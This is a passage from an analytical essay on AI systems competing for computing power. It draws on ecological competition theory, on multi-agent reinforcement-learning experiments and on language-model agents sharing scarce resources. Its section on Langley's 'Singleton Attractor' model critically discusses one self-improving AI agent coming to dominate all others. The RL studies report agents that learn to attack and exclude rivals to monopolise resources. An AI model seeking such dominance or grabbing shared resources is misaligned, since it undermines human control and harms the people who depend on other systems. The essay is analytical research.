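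Chip supply is more concentrated than chip ownership. The ownership shares in the table give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,200 before counting the smaller owners, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Nvidia supplies more than 60 per cent of AI computing power, which alone would add more than 3,600 to the same index for supply.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying to train one. In mid-2026, the best of these models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A later comparison found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A company that can accept a model a few months behind the best does not need to depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

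Control of computing power has not reliably led to success either. xAI owned most of its processors, yet Musk worried that its products were falling behind and told technical staff to focus more on revenue per processor, Kitson reports. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, but its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by September 2026, while OpenAI had reported more than $40 billion as of July. The companies count revenue differently, so the true gap may be smaller.

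New suppliers have also entered the market. In August 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Lambda and Nscale, which buy Nvidia processors and rent them out. These suppliers give developers an alternative to the largest cloud companies, but they still depend on Nvidia. Similarly, a firm that downloads an open-weight model for its route planner avoids the cost of training, but it still needs processors and electricity to run the model, and it must obtain them from the same market as everyone else.

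## When overlapping competitors coexist and when one displaces the other

Two users of the same scarce input may share it indefinitely, or one may gradually take all of it. Ecologists have studied this problem since the 1920s. In their models, the result depends on how much the competitors' needs overlap and how much better one of them copes with competition.

### Gause's cultures and the exclusion principle

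In the early 1930s, the biologist Georgy Gause grew *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, in small glass tubes. Gause's *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) describes how he put 20 individuals of each of two species into a tube and replaced the liquid every day with fresh medium containing a fixed amount of bacteria. Each day he also removed a tenth of the culture, then counted and destroyed the animals in it.

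Alone, each species multiplied until the food ran short, and then its population levelled off. Together, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both grew for about eight days, until they were using all the food. After that, *P. aurelia* gradually replaced *P. caudatum*. In further experiments of this kind, one species always displaced the other entirely.

The result was different when the competitors ate different foods. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook illustration of Gause's work, *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. *P. caudatum* ate mainly bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly yeast.

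Conditions in the tube also affected which species had the advantage. Waste from the bacteria that Gause used as food held *P. caudatum* back, while *P. aurelia* tolerated the waste better. Without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*. Gause concluded that *P. caudatum* would win where speed of feeding mattered most, and that *P. aurelia* would win where tolerance of waste mattered most.

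Under what ecologists call the *competitive exclusion principle*, the number of competing species cannot exceed the number of resources they compete for when population sizes are constant (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024, *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*). The proof for two species and one food assumes that each species' growth depends only on how much food is available. Each species then has one food level at which its births balance its deaths. The two species will almost never have exactly the same level, so no amount of food keeps both populations steady.

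The principle has exceptions. Kang and colleagues describe two species of beetle that shared the same flour for more than two years, and two species of fly that lived on the same food for over 40 weeks. In the sea, hundreds of plankton species live on a few nutrients. Species may coexist because conditions change before one displaces the others, because different species outcompete the rest in different places, or because one species' waste feeds another.

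### The Lotka–Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed equations for competition between species, which Gause adapted. Mustafin and Kantarbayeva (2021), in *Resource competition and technological diversity*, give his version for two species:

Growth of species 1 = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) ÷ K₁

Growth of species 2 = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) ÷ K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and "growth" is the change in each per unit of time.
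- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each species multiplies when it is rare and has no competitors.
- K₁ and K₂, the *carrying capacities*, are the populations that each species reaches on its own.
- a₁₂ is how much one member of species 2 holds back species 1, compared with one more member of species 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 have the same effect as one of species 1's own.
- a₂₁ is the effect of species 1 on species 2, measured in the same way.

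Both species survive if each can recover from very low numbers. When species 1 is rare and species 2 has reached K₂, the first equation gives positive growth only if a₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. Likewise, species 2 can recover only if a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. If both conditions hold, the species coexist. If only one holds, the species that can recover displaces the other. If neither holds, the outcome depends on the starting numbers, and the species that arrived first usually wins.

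In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) fitted the equations to Gause's data with modern software and found a close match for the two *Paramecium* species. But a good fit does not show why one species harms another, because the coefficients combine every kind of harm, from eating the same food to releasing toxins.

### Chesson's condition

The ecologist Peter Chesson showed that the two recovery conditions amount to a comparison between niche overlap and relative fitness. In Gause's notation:

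ρ = √(a₁₂ × a₂₁)

Fitness ratio = (K₁ ÷ K₂) × √(a₂₁ ÷ a₁₂)

Here ρ (rho) is niche overlap. The fitness ratio is higher if species 1 can maintain a larger population, or if it limits species 2 more than species 2 limits it.

For both species to recover, K₁/K₂ must be greater than a₁₂ and less than 1/a₂₁. Multiplying all three quantities by √(a₂₁ ÷ a₁₂) gives the condition for coexistence that Terry (2024), in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, and many other ecologists use:

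ρ < fitness ratio < 1/ρ

The greater the overlap, the narrower this range becomes:

| Niche overlap (ρ) | Fitness ratio at which the stronger species displaces the other |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |

When ρ is 0.5, one competitor can be almost twice as fit as the other without displacing it, but when ρ is 0.9, an advantage of about 11 per cent is enough to displace it.

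Competitors can coexist in unequal numbers. Suppose two species would reach populations of 150 and 100 on their own, and both competition coefficients are 0.5. Together they settle at about 133 and 33, so the weaker species survives with a third of the population it would have alone. If both coefficients rise to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the weaker species dies out.

Gause's figures show how small an advantage is enough for one species to displace another when overlap is complete. In one medium, *P. aurelia* reached a volume of 105 units alone and *P. caudatum* reached 64. He calculated from these figures that a given volume of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as the same volume of *P. aurelia*, and he used 1.64 and 0.61 as the competition coefficients. Both ρ and the fitness ratio then come out at almost exactly 1, which would give neither species an advantage.

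Gause thought *P. aurelia* won mainly because he destroyed a sample each day. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so it replaced more of what was lost. Adding a steady loss of a tenth a day to the equations gives *P. aurelia* a fitness advantage of only about 4 per cent, but with complete overlap any advantage is enough to displace the other species.

### How ρ differs from Pianka's index

Pianka's index compares the proportions in which two species use resources, whereas ρ depends on how much each species reduces the other's growth. The ecologist Robert MacArthur linked the two by deriving competition coefficients from resource use. In his model, as Mustafin and Kantarbayeva present it, a resource counts for more if consumers gain more from each unit of it, if there would be more of it without them, or if it recovers slowly from use. If every resource counts equally and the proportions reflect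 how fast each species takes up each resource, ρ equals Pianka's index.

For AI systems, Pianka's index and ρ could be very different. In the invented example of the coding assistant and the route planner, Pianka's index starts at 0.06 because each system relies mainly on its own data. But if computing power is the only input that limits either system, ρ is 1, because only limiting inputs count towards it. In the later stage, Pianka's index is 0.84, but ρ would be close to zero if computing power were plentiful by then and each system's growth depended on access to its own data.

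### The R* rule

The ecologist David Tilman developed a theory of competition that, unlike the Lotka–Volterra equations, specifies what the species are competing for. It is based on a quantity called R* ("R star"), the lowest level of a resource at which a species can maintain its population. When a single resource is limiting, the species with the lowest R* should displace the others.

Suppose species A needs at least 3 units of a nutrient in the water and species B needs at least 5. On its own, B grows until it reduces the nutrient to 5 units. If A then arrives, it can still grow, so it reduces the nutrient further, to 3 units. B can't maintain itself at that level and dies out.

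With two limiting resources, both species can survive if each has the lower R* for one of them. For example, A might need less nitrogen and B less phosphorus. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* adds that each species must consume relatively more of the resource that limits it more. Phosphorus limits A, so A must use relatively more phosphorus, which restrains its own growth more than B's. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* notes that the supply of the two resources must also be suitably balanced. If nitrogen is always plentiful, only phosphorus matters and B wins.

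The rule has done well in tests, many of them with algae. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, about 75 per cent of the tests in one review supported the theory's predictions. Of 25 studies of phytoplankton, 23 supported it strongly. Much less is known about how well it predicts competition in natural communities, where conditions vary.

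The relevant resources can also be hard to identify. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes two plankton species with almost the same R* for phosphorus. The researchers expected the species' relative numbers to drift at random, but the cultures settled at the same proportions whatever the starting numbers, because the two species used different colours of light.

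Mustafin and Kantarbayeva applied similar reasoning to technologies. In their model, a technology is a population of similar firms, and each firm's output depends on whichever input is in shortest supply. A technology's competitiveness for a resource is one divided by the amount each firm needs to break even. Several technologies can coexist only if each is the best competitor for one resource and a worse competitor for the others. The model suits AI better than a simple overlap index because it accounts for inputs that firms need together. However, it assumes that resources arrive at a constant rate, whereas the supply of AI chips has been growing quickly.

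### Experiments with yeast, flowers and flies

In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* (2022), Barber, Nicholson and colleagues grew baker's yeast and a bacterium from sourdough together in 96 cultures, and each species alone in 48, for about 925 generations, or just over a year. At the end, 95 of the 96 mixed cultures still contained both species.

The researchers then took three strains of the bacterium that had evolved alone and paired them with various strains of yeast. Two of the three had largely lost the ability to coexist with yeast. One survived in only eight of 28 cultures, and the other in only four of 28. The third survived in all of its cultures, though in lower average numbers.

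Across the pairings, differences in fitness accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how well the two species coexisted, and differences in niche accounted for 8.5 per cent. These figures depend on how the researchers measured each quantity. They calculated fitness from the density each species reached alone, which corresponds to K₁/K₂ and omits the other part of Chesson's ratio. Niche differences would also predict little if they varied little between the pairings. The result is good evidence that a change in fitness can end coexistence, but it does not show that niches matter less in general. *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences*, a study of plants, cites earlier work that gives niche differences the larger role.

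A plant experiment is closer to the case of high overlap. Johnson and Williams (2020), in *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, grew sea blush, a wildflower native to western Canada, in pots with corn salad, a related plant from Eurasia. They found no stabilising niche difference between the two, and sea blush was fitter. A population model based on their measurements predicted that sea blush would displace corn salad in both wet and dry soil, although its advantage was smaller in dry soil. In the wild, both plants grow in the same meadows but rarely side by side, so a species that always loses in direct competition can still survive nearby.

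Terry tested whether the theory could predict when a species would disappear. He kept 240 small populations of a mountain fruit fly, raised the average temperature by 0.4°C each generation, and added a heat-tolerant competitor to half of them. Competition made the mountain flies die out sooner, and the predicted breaking point overlapped with the average time at which they died out. But predictions for individual populations were imprecise, even with only two species living in vials. Forecasts for AI systems in a changing market would probably be much less precise.

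### Competitors that evolve apart

One competitor may not displace the other if they first become less alike. In *character displacement*, competing species evolve differences that reduce their overlap. Two bird species that eat the same seeds might evolve different beak sizes, because the individuals that compete least with the other species have the most offspring.

In the yeast experiment, the yeast and the bacterium had distinct niches from the start, since each grew as well in liquid that the other had already used as in fresh liquid. Bacteria that evolved alongside yeast kept the ability to coexist with it. Those that evolved alone, without a competitor to constrain them, accumulated mutations in partly different genes. So competition may have preserved an existing separation here rather than creating a new one.

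Competitors do not always evolve apart. The study of alpine meadows also cites research in which competition limited the evolution of niche differences and led to rapid changes in fitness. Similarly, a developer under pressure from a rival can look for different customers or try to do the same work more cheaply.

### What carries over to AI systems

The nearest equivalent of fitness for an AI system is probably a low cost per unit of useful work. A model that writes slightly better code but needs ten times as much computing power could therefore be less fit than a weaker one.

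An AI system has the equivalent of a low R* if it can keep running when computing power is expensive. Suppose each hour of processor time earns the coding assistant's operator $4 and saves the route planner's operator $3. If competition raises the rental price to $3.50, the planner's operator stops renting.

In practice, however, some hours are worth more than others. The first few, which produce the day's basic schedule, might be worth $50 each, while the later ones, spent testing thousands of variations, might be worth only $3. At $3.50 an hour, the operator would give up the variations and keep the schedule, so the planner would run for fewer hours but stay in use.

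Separate customers also help systems to coexist. The coding assistant stops growing once it has served all the programmers who want it, even if processors are plentiful. Suppose that a shortage of processors accounts for half of what limits each system, and the size of its own market accounts for the other half. If each job needs the same amount of computing power, an extra planning job limits the coding assistant half as much as an extra coding job does, and the same applies in reverse. This makes ρ 0.5, so either system can be almost twice as fit as the other without displacing it. If the shortage worsens until it accounts for 90 per cent of what limits each system, ρ rises to 0.9 and an advantage of about 11 per cent is enough for one to displace the other.

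Two rival coding assistants also share customers, so their ρ would be close to 1 even without a shortage. Displacement is therefore most likely between systems that do the same job. For systems with different jobs, it becomes likely only when a shared input is the main limit on both.

Several features of AI make displacement slower or less complete than the equations suggest. The first is that developers can improve a losing system. The yeast experiment took more than a year, while a developer can retrain a model, or replace it with a copy of a better one, within months. A small advantage takes much longer than that to displace a competitor. If two systems overlap completely and the number of copies of one grows by 1 percentage point a month more than the other's, the first would take about 58 years to outnumber the second by a thousand to one.

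Owners can also subsidise a system that loses money. The system can then survive for as long as the subsidy continues, just as *P. caudatum* would survive in Gause's tube if somebody added more every day. Google uses Gemini to support its other services, so the assistant's own costs and revenue are a poor guide to whether it will survive.

If supply grows and raises both carrying capacities by the same factor, neither ρ nor the fitness ratio changes, so the same competitor eventually wins. But the growth can keep the loser from shrinking for a long time. If the supply of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and the planner's share of it halved each year, the planner's use would still rise by 25 per cent a year. If supply came to exceed demand, computing power would stop limiting either system.

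A competitor may also be a supplier, as SpaceX is to Anthropic. The Lotka–Volterra equations can represent this only if one of the competition coefficients is negative, and they then no longer describe pure competition.

### The Singleton Attractor

Langley's Singleton Attractor project (2026) applies competitive exclusion directly to AI. In *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, written under the name ninjahawk, Langley argues that if AI agents can improve themselves, one will eventually dominate all the others. Bostrom calls a world with a single highest-level decision-maker a *singleton*.

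The model combines three mechanisms. More capable agents get a larger share of a fixed stock of resources, agents that use the same resources compete as in the Lotka–Volterra equations, and capability feeds its own growth:

Growth of capability = S^(1 − β)

S is the agent's capability. It grows more slowly than exponentially when β (beta) is positive, exponentially when β is zero, and so fast that it becomes infinite in a finite time when β is negative. Langley assumes that β becomes negative once an agent's capability passes a threshold.

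In one set of simulations, Langley varied how far two agents' resources overlapped and measured how many times more capable the leader was after 15 units of time:

| Resource overlap | Leader's capability relative to the other agent's |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 265,477 times |
| 0.5 | 85,290 times |
| 0.2 | 15,357 times |
| 0.1 | 3,612 times |
| 0 | 1,103 times |

ninjahawk takes the last row as evidence that separate niches do not prevent dominance. But with no overlap there is no competition for resources, so exclusion cannot explain the gap. The growth equation can. Take two agents that never interact, with starting capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and set β at −0.3. The first reaches infinite capability after 3.24 units of time and the second after 3.33, so for a short period the first is infinitely far ahead. If β is zero, the first always stays 10 per cent ahead. If β is positive, its lead shrinks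 towards nothing.

The threshold accounts for most of the result in another of Langley's comparisons. After 6.8 units of time, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as its rival if β stayed constant, and about 19 million times as capable if the leader had crossed the threshold. We cannot learn from the ecology of competition whether real AI systems will reach such a threshold, because that depends on the pace of AI research.

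An agent can also fall far behind in capability without being displaced. In the simulation with no overlap, the weaker agent keeps its own resources and continues to improve. Even if a coding assistant became a thousand times more capable, a route planner would lose processors to it only if the assistant, or its owner, had a use for the same processors and could obtain them.

Langley's treatment of cooperation relies on another strong assumption, that allies divide their resources equally. In the simulation, eight agents pooled their efforts against a ninth and together received 88 per cent of the resources. Each ended up with about 11 per cent, against the ninth agent's 12 per cent, so the ninth crossed the threshold first. Eight companies could instead give most of their processors to one shared project, or share what they learned. Langley accepts that a full merger would work, but regards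 the merged agent as another candidate for dominance.

Even in this model, dominance is not certain if new competitors arrive quickly enough. The established leader survived in 99 per cent of trials when entrants were rare, in 48 per cent when one arrived per unit of time on average, and in none when about six arrived. These results apply only before the leader crosses the threshold. After that, newcomers would soon need implausibly high starting capability to catch up. Langley describes the results as numerical findings rather than proofs, and acknowledges that the model has no geography and omits much of the detail of real systems. The model also has no owners who could subsidise or retrain a losing agent, and weaker agents cannot copy stronger ones.

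## How agents trained by reinforcement learning divide or contest resources

Ecological models of competition usually fix the competitors' needs and abilities in advance, but in *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents learn how to deal with one another. Several agents act in the same simulated world, and each receives a reward after every action. A learning algorithm adjusts each agent's policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. The agents often learn separately and treat one another as part of the environment, so when one improves, the others face a different problem. Researchers can vary the supply of a resource, the agents' abilities or the number of agents, and see whether the agents fight, share or keep apart.

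### Scarcity and foresight

The best-known early experiments come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games.

In Gathering, the agents move around a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

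In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing a prey. Either can catch it alone, but both receive a larger reward if the other wolf is nearby at the time. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

In Gathering, the researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed the rival. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired most often where apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences mostly appeared early in training. Later changes in how often the agents fired were almost always increases.

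Many of these settings amounted to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more often in Gathering and hunted alone more often in Wolfpack. In Gathering this is probably because an attack takes time now and helps only later, once the rival is gone. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack. This may be one reason a longer horizon did not strengthen the negative correlation in Harris and Suo's gridworlds, where no resource ran down.

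Training on a larger store of past experience made agents less aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that practice helps agents dodge the beam in Gathering more than it helps them aim it, and that it helps the wolves in Wolfpack coordinate.

### Why larger networks had opposite effects

The researchers also compared two sizes of neural network, which they interpreted as a difference in cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks attacked more often in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack.

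This is because the extra capacity helps agents learn whichever policy is harder. In Gathering, attacking is harder because an agent must track and hit a moving rival, which it can almost ignore while collecting apples peacefully. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it requires coordinating with the other wolf.

Greater capability could therefore increase or reduce conflict. If the coding assistant and the route planner share a data centre, waiting in a queue for processors is easy, while sabotaging the other's jobs or negotiating a timetable that suits both is hard. Greater capability could make either of the harder options possible. Which one the systems would learn also depends on which earns more reward.

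The networks in these experiments were tiny by 2026 standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. More recent studies of such games have mostly varied the rewards, the layout or the number of agents, so the evidence on network size is still largely from 2017.

### More skill, or more agents, on the same supply

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) models apples that the agents can wipe out. The chance that an apple grows back at a given spot is 10 per cent per step if more than four others remain nearby, 5 per cent if three or four remain, and 1 per cent if one or two remain. If none remain, no apple grows back there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets the whole reward for it, but all the agents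 lose the apples that would have grown there later.

The agents went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, they collected apples as they came across them. Apples stayed plentiful, so the total harvest was high, and the agents learned not to use their beams, which brought no benefit.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map partway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
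3. After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest began to recover. The agents had learned to hit one another with their beams, each hit removing a rival for 25 steps. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples could grow back.

In the second phase, the shortage appeared because the agents became more skilled. Their number, their goals and the rules of regrowth stayed the same. The recovery came from excluding rivals, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) also attributes sustainability in this game to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

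A newer experiment, described in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), used a similar game, Commons Harvest, and added agents one at a time until there were seven. With two to four agents, the apples lasted in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate them all. The researchers explain that each agent bears a smaller share of the loss from overharvesting as the group grows. However, the first agents had trained for longer by the time the later ones joined, so greater skill may also have contributed. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that the ratio of supply to users also matters for language models.

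The collapse also occurs with more recent learning algorithms. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three layouts of Commons Harvest. The table compares the average harvest when each agent received only its own reward with the average when each received the group's total reward.

| Layout | Own reward only | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 67 | 420 |
| Two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
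| Two rooms with two entrances each | 69 | 342 |

Agents that received only their own rewards left fewer than two apples on the map on average, while those with shared rewards left about 18 to 24. The self-interested agents did not recover as the 2017 agents did. One possible reason is that all agents used the same network in the main training runs, which makes it harder for one to become a guard while another forages. Another is that a hit in this version sends the rival back to a starting point, which may relieve pressure on the apples less than a long absence would.

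### Excluding rivals, and alternatives to it

Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably. The other agents exhausted most of the remaining area and collected fewer apples.

This is one of the few experiments in which one agent has an ability the others lack. The stronger agent did not try to take the whole map, probably because it could guard only a small area. A system that could guard many places at once might behave differently.

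In another test, all the agents had beams but the researchers changed the walls. Regions with only one entrance were easier to defend, and the agents' harvests became less equal. The first agent to learn how to keep others out gained a large advantage. This advantage faded when the regions were equally rich, but lasted when one region had denser, faster-growing apples. Where there were no walls, or the walls had several entrances, learning first brought no lasting benefit.

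Walls can also limit the damage one agent does. Guo and colleagues mixed cooperative agents with selfish ones and found that a single selfish agent could ruin the harvest in an open field. When there were two rooms with one entrance each, it took more than one selfish agent to do so, because an agent that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. Separate supplies of computing power could protect AI systems in a similar way, although whoever controlled access to a supply could also shut others out.

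Agents may also settle who gives way to whom. In animals, a *dominance hierarchy* is a ranking in which weaker individuals yield to stronger ones. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents could develop such a ranking, enforce it and pass it on to new populations without being programmed to. The weaker agents still lose out, but the group can resolve disputes without fighting each time.

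Developers can also train agents to show restraint. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, ranked whole episodes by a group outcome, such as how evenly the agents shared the harvest or how rarely they removed one another. They trained a model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the agents' rewards. These agents came closer to the chosen outcome than agents with ordinary rewards did, and learned to hold back when apples were scarce.

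This method works most easily when one organisation trains all the agents, which is not the case with rival developers. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which includes a four-agent version of Gathering, cooperation results from optimising all the agents together. It is not an equilibrium that self-interested agents would reach on their own.

Small language models trained by reinforcement learning have also shown restraint. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), about two agents harvested apples in the game Commons Harvest while the others waited, which preserved the apples but barely affected the reward.

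### More separate populations

Agents can also avoid competition by moving to different places. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a large simulated world modelled on online role-playing games. Agents must find food and water to stay alive, and their only reward is 1 for each step they survive. Water never runs out, but food grows back slowly after an agent eats it. Agents can attack one another.

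The researchers divided the agents into one, two, four or eight populations. Agents in the same population shared a network, and each population learned separately. A single population tended to explore one long path into the map. With eight populations, each tended to keep to its own region and explored less deeply.

The proposed explanation for this separation is that agents with the same network cannot outcompete one another, so each population does best in an area with enough food for all its members. The populations separated only if the world was large and rich enough. *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports that separation increased with the number of populations up to eight, but that by 32 the populations had run out of distinct ways to explore the map.

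The evidence is mainly maps of where each population went, so it is hard to tell how much their ranges overlapped. The populations had separated by place, much as two AI systems might use different data centres, but they still needed the same kinds of resource, food and water.

Competition also seems to have made the agents more capable. When Suarez and colleagues put agents from different experiments into the same world, those trained in larger groups always survived longer. Capability may therefore result partly from competition as well as cause it, so it is harder to tell which came first when capable systems compete.

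### Competition for a single prize

In Li (2026), *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, the learners could not move away from one another. Li had groups of eight learners make predictions using real data from six fields: cryptocurrency, commodity prices, weather, sunlight, New York taxi traffic and air quality. Conditions in each field varied. For example, commodity prices could be rising, falling, stable or volatile. Each trial had 500 rounds:

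1. The researcher draws one condition at random, and all the learners face it.
2. Each learner chooses one of five prediction methods, favouring those that have helped it win in that condition before.
3. The learner with the best result wins the round.
4. Only the winner learns. It becomes more confident in the method it used, and its *affinity* for the current condition rises.

Li measured specialisation by how unevenly a learner's affinity is spread over the conditions. The index is 0 if the spread is even and 1 if all of it is on one condition:

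Specialisation = 1 − H ÷ log R

Here R is the number of conditions and H is the entropy of the affinities, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. With four conditions, a learner that puts 70 per cent of its affinity on one and divides the rest equally scores about 0.32. At 92 per cent, it scores about 0.74.

| Learners | Average specialisation |
|---|---|
| All use the single best method | 0.002 |
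| Choose methods at random | 0.127 |
| Standard multi-agent methods, four fields only | 0.167 |
| Compete for a single prize | 0.329 |
| Compete, with a bonus for specialising | 0.747 |

Competition alone produced about 2.5 times as much specialisation as random choice, with average specialisation ranging from 0.256 for sunlight to 0.501 for air quality. The much higher figure of 0.747 comes from a version that directly encouraged specialisation by increasing a learner's score when the current condition was its favourite.

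Li's very large effect sizes also come from the version with the bonus. They are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. A value of 0.8 usually counts as large, and Li's range from about 16 to 32. But they compare the learners with a group whose members all use the same method, so its specialisation is almost zero by design. Comparing 0.329 with 0.127 is a better guide to the effect of competition alone.

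Li compares the result to species evolving to use different resources and so competing less, but the process is somewhat different. Without the bonus, a learner's affinity does not affect its choices, so it does not seek out conditions with fewer rivals. Instead, a learner that wins in one condition gets better at choosing methods for it and is then more likely to win there again, so early success can lead to specialisation.

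Only one learner wins the prize each round, and Li expects specialisation to be weaker if several could win. Many AI markets allow more than one winner. For example, several companies can sell coding assistants at once. Specialised learners may still need the same inputs. Two forecasting systems could specialise in different kinds of weather and continue to compete for the same processors.

Groups of specialised learners predicted about 27 per cent better on average than groups that all used the single best method. Li did not test an equally varied group without competition, so the gain may come from variety in general.

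### Dividing the work, and trading

Agents can also specialise because they share a goal and would otherwise get in each other's way. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that cook soup in the game Overcooked and receive the same reward. It predicted that the agents would specialise when a bottleneck, such as a single pot or a narrow passage, made it inefficient for both to do the whole job in parallel.

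The prediction depends on how much faster the work would go if a second agent did every part of it too:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ Σ(f ÷ s)

Suppose one agent spends half its time on a cooking job doing work that needs the only pot, which a second agent can't speed up. Two agents can do the other half at the same time, so it takes half as long. Working separately, they would finish in 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the time one agent takes, which makes them only about 1.33 times as fast. They might do better to divide the work, with one bringing ingredients and the other serving.

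In the first experiment, agents specialised more when the predicted speed-up was lower, though the relationship was moderate. The prediction was much more accurate once the researchers controlled for differences such as kitchen size. In larger kitchens, agents specialised even when two generalists should have been faster. Specialisation is therefore not always the most efficient arrangement, and may reflect the difficulty of learning to coordinate.

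The way agents choose actions can also affect how they divide work. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, small language models played Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The models took on separate roles when they chose from a menu of actions, but the roles disappeared when the models had to write out map coordinates.

Agents with different abilities can also trade for what they need. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between 16 teams of eight agents in a later version of Neural MMO. The agents could train eight skills, gather different materials, and buy and sell equipment in a shared market. Participants trained most of the submitted policies by reinforcement learning.

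When the agents ran out of room to carry goods, they tended to keep weapons and healing potions and sell other goods. They asked higher prices for better weapons, and sometimes cut the price of the best tools when they were too expensive to sell.

Trade did not prevent conflict, and the winning entry was also notably aggressive. Most participants had designed their agents to avoid fights and survive as long as possible, so an aggressive team could grow stronger early and defeat them later. The rules encouraged aggression too, because teams earned half a point for each opponent they defeated and a shrinking safe area eventually forced the survivors together. The organisers had built the skills and the market into the game, so the contest shows that agents can use such institutions, but not that they would create them.

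### An experiment that is still missing

Most of these studies test whether agents that start with the same needs become different. But the main question about specialised AI systems is whether systems that start with different needs come to depend on the same resources as they become more capable. Gathering cannot be used to answer this question because apples are the only resource, so the agents' needs overlap completely from the start.

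Few studies start with agents specialised for different jobs and raise only their capability. Leibo and colleagues varied network size, but their agents all had the same job. Perolat and colleagues gave one agent an extra ability, but it collected the same apples as the rest. Yang and colleagues came closer by simulating an assistant and a bystander with different jobs and varying the assistant's abilities, but the bystander never learned.

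A suitable experiment could use one agent that earns rewards only for red apples and another that earns them only for blue ones. Both could also collect from a limited supply of batteries, which let them move faster. Researchers would increase the size of the agents' networks while keeping the rewards, the map, the amount of training and the supply of batteries the same. They would measure how much effort each agent put into collecting batteries, how often the batteries ran out, and whether the agents attacked each other, took turns or moved apart. Repeating the test with plentiful batteries would show whether any conflict depended on scarcity, and enlarging only one network would show whether the weaker agent lost access to the batteries.

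## How language-model agents behave when a shared resource is scarce

In each round of a game, a language-model agent reads a description of the situation and chooses an action. It already has tendencies from its training, unlike an agent that learns the game from scratch by reinforcement learning. Thousands of agents can run on copies of one model, so the users of a shared resource may be much more alike than a crowd of people would be.

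### The El Farol problem

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar, El Farol, that is worth visiting only if it isn't too full. Everyone decides separately whether to go. If they all rely on the same forecast of a quiet night, they all go, and the forecast turns out to be wrong.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) presents a simple model of AI agents that share electricity, bandwidth or computing power. In each round, every agent either requests one unit or holds back, without knowing what the others will do. An *overload* is a round in which requests exceed capacity. The *capacity ratio* is the number of agents the resource can serve at once divided by the number that may want it.

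One simple policy is for each agent to request at random, with a probability equal to the capacity ratio. With three agents and one place, each requests with probability 1/3:

- Nobody requests in (2/3)³ = 8/27 of rounds.
- Exactly one agent requests in 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27 of rounds.
- Two or three agents request in the remaining 7/27, or 25.9 per cent, which are overloads.

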